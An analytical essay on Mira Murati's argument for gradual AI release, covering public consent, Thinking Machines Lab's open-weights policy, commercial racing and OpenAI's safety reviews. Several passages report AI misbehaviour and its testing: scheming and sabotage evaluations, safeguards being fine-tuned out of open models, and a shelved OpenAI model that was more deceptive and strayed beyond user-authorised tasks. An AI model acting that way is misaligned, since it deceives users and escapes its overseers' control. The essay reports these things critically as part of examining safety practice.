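Murati's "not that far ahead" matters to her argument because people can't prepare for a model by using a very different one. Outsiders couldn't check the claim in 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models* took it to mean that no major leap was imminent, and noted that OpenAI had only just begun training its next frontier models. Three months later OpenAI released o1, one of the jumps on Mowshowitz's list. Either the gap in June was larger than Murati suggested, or a small gap could become a large one in three months.

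In April 2026 Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, reported that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) recounts that Anthropic first gave the model to a small group of trusted organisations so that they could prepare their defences.

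Murati's claim may have been true when she made it, but it doesn't fit Mythos Preview. While Anthropic restricted access, most people could not use the model to learn what it could do in a cyberattack, and a few specialists prepared for everyone else. This is probably a better way to deal with a software vulnerability than letting everyone experience it, but the public must trust the developer's choice of specialists.

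### Pace and consent

Even when the public gets access, it may not have long to adapt. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) compares two models that Murati's new company released just over three months apart. On AutomationBench-AA, a test of agents, the score rose from 5% to 46%. People can get used to a new chatbot in an afternoon, but a school or a court may need a year to change its rules. By then, the model it has experience with may have mostly fallen out of use.

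Murati raised a related worry in June 2026, when, according to The Next Web, she warned more than once that people could give up control to AI too early and end up with a worse future. The warning concerns how much people delegate to AI, which a release policy only partly controls. Even if a developer releases an agent very slowly, its first customers can let it run unsupervised from the first day.

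Whether the public agreed to take part in this gradual release is a separate problem. Swisher complained to Murati that earlier technology companies had made everyone their beta testers, which no carmaker could get away with. Murati answered that OpenAI's staff would feel the consequences too and had a moral duty to get it right. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public".

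The philosopher Ibo van de Poel offers a more precise way to judge this in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). Because nobody can predict all the effects of a new technology, he treats its introduction as a social experiment and adapts the ethics of medical research to it. Among his conditions, iterative deployment does fairly well on those that require experimenters to increase the scale deliberately, monitor the results, contain the risks and be able to stop. It does worse on those that require the subjects to know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw, and a democratically legitimate body to approve it.

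People who use ChatGPT can close their accounts, but a teacher can't opt out of pupils using it, and someone whose voice a fraudster copies never signed up for anything. Developers can't realistically ask everyone affected for permission, because then anyone could veto any technology. Democratic approval is the obvious substitute. Murati did call for regulation, but OpenAI kept releasing models without waiting for it. People outside the company therefore shared responsibility for the consequences without having much say in the decision to release them.

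### When release cannot be undone

Murati announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, with a culture of open science among its priorities, according to Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*. The company's website called its approach to safety empirical and iterative. The company wanted to combine research with careful real-world testing, and expected methods such as red-teaming and monitoring after release to help with more capable systems later. Its position is very close to OpenAI's and shares the continuity assumption.

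Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) announced the release of the full weights of the company's first model on 15 July 2026, a step OpenAI had avoided with GPT-3. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) announced the same for a smaller model on 30 July. A developer can still learn from how people use an open model, at least when they report it. But it can't monitor or fix copies on other people's computers, so the lessons protect only users of later models. More of the evidence therefore has to come before release.

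*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published by Thinking Machines Lab on 31 July, acknowledges that releasing weights is irreversible and commits the company to choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. A model might go first to a limited group through an API, then to the public under monitoring. Next, customers could fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) through Tinker, a service that keeps the weights under the company's control. Fine-tuning allows more misuse than ordinary API access, but the company can still watch for misuse and cut people off. The company would consider publishing the weights only after these steps, and it might decide not to.

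The decision also depends on conditions outside the laboratory, since a model that is too dangerous to publish today may become safe to publish once defenders have patched their systems. The company acknowledged that defenders need capable models to build defences, but that wider access also helps attackers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise argues for sharing more capable models under the right conditions and restricting them when there is a credible threat of misuse.

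Before publishing Inkling, the company ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model treated vulnerable users. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned its models to see how harmful they could become, because anyone can train the safeguards out of an open-weights model. It concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

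Comparing new models with existing ones has a weakness, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose every new open model adds 2% to the total risk, which each developer considers immaterial. After 30 releases the total has risen by about 81%, although nobody has broken the rule. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* similarly objects that such judgements rest on a moving target and on companies' internal frameworks, with no outside oversight. Outsiders also had limited material for checking Inkling. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found its model card, which describes the model and its tests, much shorter than he had come to expect from US developers.

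Thinking Machines conceded that its policy was not a complete release standard. The company had not decided what evidence should justify each step or what should stop one, and it planned to publish more detail later.

In July, Axios pointed out in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) that the company's later models might not be open. On 5 November, the company launched Inkling 2 Small on Tinker with closed weights. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab cited its July policy and said it intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. Artificial Analysis calculated that publishing the weights would make the model the highest-scoring open-weights model from outside China.

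During the closed period the company could still change its mind, a chance it would lose on publication. But a week is only long enough to catch faults that show up quickly, and a company that has already announced a date will find it harder to act on a bad result. The company had also tried early versions on OpenCode, a coding tool, under the name Fledge-Alpha, to see how well the model coded in the real world. Murati had stressed this side of learning from users when she first talked about contact with reality.

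## Whether the argument serves commercial competition

OpenAI says it releases models to learn about safety, but it also sells them, and critics raise two objections. Some say that safety is an excuse for releasing models to gain revenue, data and market position. Others accept that a developer may be sincere, but say that its releases still push rivals to hurry, which could do more harm than the lessons prevent. Evidence of a developer's sincerity would therefore answer only the first objection.

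### Safety, products and revenue

OpenAI's safety and commercial motives are hard to separate in its dealings with early business customers. Fast Company Middle East reported in early 2023 that many companies paid to build OpenAI's models into their software and agreed to send feedback, which OpenAI used to improve the models. OpenAI also learned how to deter spammers by helping its most prized customers try to break their own applications. Customers could refuse to share their data, but then their applications might not work as well. The feedback therefore made the models both safer and more useful, and more useful models attract more paying customers, who supply more feedback.

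OpenAI's revenue was about $30 million in 2022, and the company at first expected $200 million in 2023. By October 2023 it was reportedly on track for more than $1 billion, according to *Who is Mira Murati?*, a Fortune interview by Robison and Lev-Ram (2023). Murati told them that OpenAI had changed from a nonprofit because supercomputers are expensive.

Murati's argument could be right even if the developer profits from gradual release, because profit doesn't affect whether users reveal dangers that laboratory tests miss. The profit motive matters where outsiders have to trust the developer's judgement. Her argument doesn't set a pace, so a company can accept all of it and still choose the speed that suits its sales. The company's own staff also decide whether the remaining risk is low enough.

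Outsiders can learn more from decisions in which safety and revenue conflict. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner discuss how to interpret such decisions in *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They define costly signals as statements or actions that will lose the sender something, such as money or reputation, if it fails to make good on them. One kind is a public commitment to test models, which is embarrassing to break, and another is investment in testing facilities, which requires the company to spend money from the start.

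The best evidence that a release policy is meant to improve safety would be delays that lose the company sales and reviews that can stop a launch. A company that only wants to look careful can easily publish principles, but it is less likely to give up several months of revenue. Even so, a delay could have another explanation, because companies also postpone products that don't work yet.

### The timing of ChatGPT

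Murati said that OpenAI released ChatGPT to learn from its users. Other accounts add that it wanted to get ahead of its competitors. Willison, in a note on the early 2023 article *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, highlighted its report that OpenAI released the chatbot mainly to avoid being upstaged. An article on ChatGPT's third anniversary, quoted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, says Altman hoped to beat a competitor to market and to see how ordinary people would use the company's AI. Some employees were nervous that OpenAI was rushing out an unfinished product.

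Altman's second motive is the one Murati gave, so her account may be accurate but incomplete. Learning from users is a reason to release a chatbot at some point, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had to do it in November 2022. A competitor's plans would explain the timing.

Murati herself had complained about the hurry. Two months before ChatGPT launched, she wrote a list of criticisms that she apparently shared with Altman. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes from the list. Murati wrote that the company's most cited goal was $100 million in revenue, more than three times what it made that year. Altman's position, she wrote, was that "it didn't matter how we got to this number". She described OpenAI's approach in practice as "do-everything and do it fast". Field does not connect these complaints with ChatGPT, but they are the best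 evidence of strong commercial pressure at the time, because they come from the executive who publicly defended the release.

OpenAI didn't prepare for the launch as if it were a major safety experiment. Many employees, including some in safety functions, didn't realise it had happened, according to a report quoted by Willison (2023). Shivon Zilis, a former board member, testified in 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Zilis was not a neutral witness, because she was giving evidence in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who is the father of four of her children and owns the company she works for.

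According to the report that Willison quoted, employees who knew about the launch bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. OpenAI's staff evidently weren't expecting to take over a market, which supports Murati's statement that the response surprised them. But some of the people responsible for safety didn't know that the launch had begun, which made it hard to run as a controlled experiment.

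### How one release hurries others

After ChatGPT's success, Google fast-tracked its own chatbot, Bard, and China's Baidu announced one called Ernie. Fast Company Middle East reported that a botched demonstration of Bard cut Google's market value by $100 billion in a day, while Baidu's shares rose 15% on its announcement. Investors thus rewarded Baidu for joining the race and punished Google for a public mistake. Murati made a similar point about customers when she told Swisher that nobody wants a product that creates safety or reputational scandals. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to avoid failures that people can see, but much less reason to run safety tests that outsiders wouldn't notice were missing.

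Gradual release can make one developer's system safer and still increase the total risk of a serious accident. Suppose three developers each have a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, independently of one another. The chance of at least one accident is about 5.9%. One developer releases early and learns enough from its users to halve its risk. If the other two cut their testing to keep up and their risk rises to 3% each, the chance of at least one accident rises to about 6.9%.

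How much ChatGPT contributed to the race depends on what rivals would have done without it. Stability AI had already released its image generator to the public in August 2022. If another company was about to launch a chatbot, OpenAI may have brought the race forward by only a few months, although companies are already racing if each releases early because it expects the others to.

OpenAI warned in the GPT-4 system card, a safety document in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), that racing between developers could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring forward more powerful AI. It called this "acceleration risk" and gave it as one reason for spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before launch. It also recruited expert forecasters to predict how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the release would affect the risk. They predicted that waiting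 another six months and publicizing the release more quietly would each reduce acceleration. OpenAI added that recent releases had shown the limits of quiet publicity when a new capability is easy to use. ChatGPT, launched as a low-key research preview, is the obvious example.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without the further delay. The forecast doesn't prove that this was a mistake, because the forecasters predicted only that waiting would mean less acceleration, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the benefits of release. The company was also candid in publishing a finding that critics could use against it. Still, it released the model after describing racing as a concern of particular importance and despite having evidence that waiting would help.

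In the interview that SecurityWeek reprinted, Murati answered that OpenAI "did not rush out GPT-4" and cited the six-month delay. The delay held back a valuable product, which supports her answer.

She was less convincing on the letter calling for a six-month pause. She said some of its statements were plainly untrue, since OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. If that was so, a six-month pause would have been a small sacrifice for OpenAI, as long as its rivals paused too. A public promise to pause would also have been harder to abandon than a plan, because breaking it would have damaged the company's reputation. But she had a point that signing a letter doesn't coordinate anyone, because it gives companies no way to check whether the others have stopped.

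*Decoding Intentions* compares OpenAI's conduct with Anthropic's. According to the paper, researchers interested in GPT-4's risks received its system card well, but the card was less successful as a sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Imbrie and colleagues presumed that OpenAI hadn't published such detailed tests for ChatGPT because customers were already using the underlying model widely. Anthropic, by contrast, had delayed releasing its chatbot, Claude. Toner co-wrote this criticism in her role at CSET while she sat on OpenAI's board.

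A delay is stronger evidence of a company's motives than a document because the company gives up more by delaying. But Anthropic's restraint didn't prevent the race, since OpenAI launched anyway. A company that waits alone can lose its lead while the public gets the technology from someone else at about the same time, as happened with OpenAI's Voice Engine.

Some of the disagreement about pace began inside OpenAI. In *Meet the Mind Behind ChatGPT*, the 2023 television interview, Murati said people had left to start other organisations "because of disagreements on the strategy around deployment". She didn't name anyone, but former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in 2021. Her remark makes it harder to dismiss objections to OpenAI's pace as uninformed suspicion from outsiders.

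### Whether OpenAI's incentives held

Murati accepted the second objection in principle. She told Robison and Lev-Ram in October 2023 that the downside of competition was "a race to the bottom on safety", and that each company had to commit to resisting that pressure. She also thought competition could produce progress and better products. She said OpenAI had "the right incentives", and she was confident that their structure would hold even as investors expected a return. She was less sure that the company could predict what new models would do.

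Under the unusual structure she had in mind, a nonprofit board governed OpenAI and the company capped investors' profits, though Microsoft could still reportedly earn as much as $92 billion. Natasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had believed the organisation was "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to Piedmont Exedra.

The first serious test came about six weeks after Murati's interview, when the board fired Altman. The chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, sided with Altman and offered to hire OpenAI's whole staff. More than 750 employees threatened to leave, with Murati's name first on their letter, and Altman was back within days. Murati later testified that she had feared the company would collapse completely. Her fear was reasonable, but the board had legal authority over Altman and could not enforce its decision when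 the staff and Microsoft opposed it.

OpenAI completed its conversion to a for-profit company in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman argued in court that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. He may be right about the money, but Murati's reassurance in 2023 rested on an arrangement that OpenAI later decided it could not afford to keep.

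Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Swisher asked Murati about this the following month. Murati said she had great respect for Leike but disagreed that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. She said his team was one of many working on safety, and that people were wrong to treat safety and capability as separate. Swisher then raised the accusation that OpenAI just wanted the money. Murati called that "overly cynical" and told her to look at the company's track record.

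OpenAI's track record is relevant to whether its releases had caused a disaster, but Leike was complaining about its process. A company can neglect its checks many times before anything goes wrong. Outsiders also had trouble judging the process. Just before the interview, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

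### The Deployment Safety Board

Some of that process became public in May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor, accused the company of betraying its charitable mission. On 6 May the court saw a video deposition in which Murati discussed the Deployment Safety Board, the internal OpenAI body that reviewed models before release.

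Sam Altman had told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the board. Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that she answered "No" when lawyers asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she replied "Not always" when lawyers asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023.

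*Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* notes that the New Yorker identified the model in Murati's testimony as GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. If the New Yorker is right, Murati's testimony contradicts the lawyer's claim, because she said the review took place.

Murati described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related". She had wanted him to lead clearly and stop undermining her. She did not testify that he was trading safety for revenue, and critics shouldn't cite her as evidence that he was. But her account shows a weakness in the review. It went ahead because Murati doubted what Altman had told her and asked someone else. A less suspicious executive, or one with less authority, might have let the model through without it.

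Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Campbell didn't think this model posed a huge risk, but she said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", as TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported. The incident showed that even a careful review by the board is of little use if a commercial partner can deploy the model first.

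When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, Campbell conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. This weakens Musk's position more than it helps OpenAI's, because if competition lowers standards across the industry, a company can be better than a rival and still be less careful than it should be.

Altman told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". OpenAI argued that Elon Musk's lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor. On 19 May, Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the jury had rejected the suit. The verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled Murati about the review.

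### Shorter tests and a cancelled launch

OpenAI's testing periods became much shorter after Murati left. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, which covers 2025, reports that the Financial Times found the company was giving testers a few days for evaluations that had previously taken weeks or months. Some of this may be harmless, since testers can automate more of their work and a new model may differ little from the last one. But one would also expect a race to shorten testing. Murati's main evidence that OpenAI didn't rush had been her six months of work on GPT-4, and the company no longer worked at that pace.

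In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, also cited reporting that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised. A better model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the delay was short and OpenAI probably lost only a modest amount of revenue. Even so, holding back a product weeks before its planned release because of internal tests is better evidence of restraint than any of the company's statements about its incentives, though it happened two years after Murati left.

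That same week, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that this approach no longer works as AI grows more capable (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). He thought the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care, and wanted AI developers to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep a single human mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

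The cancelled launch doesn't fully answer Robinson, who had also pointed to OpenAI's failure to control its AI during testing, before any decision about release.
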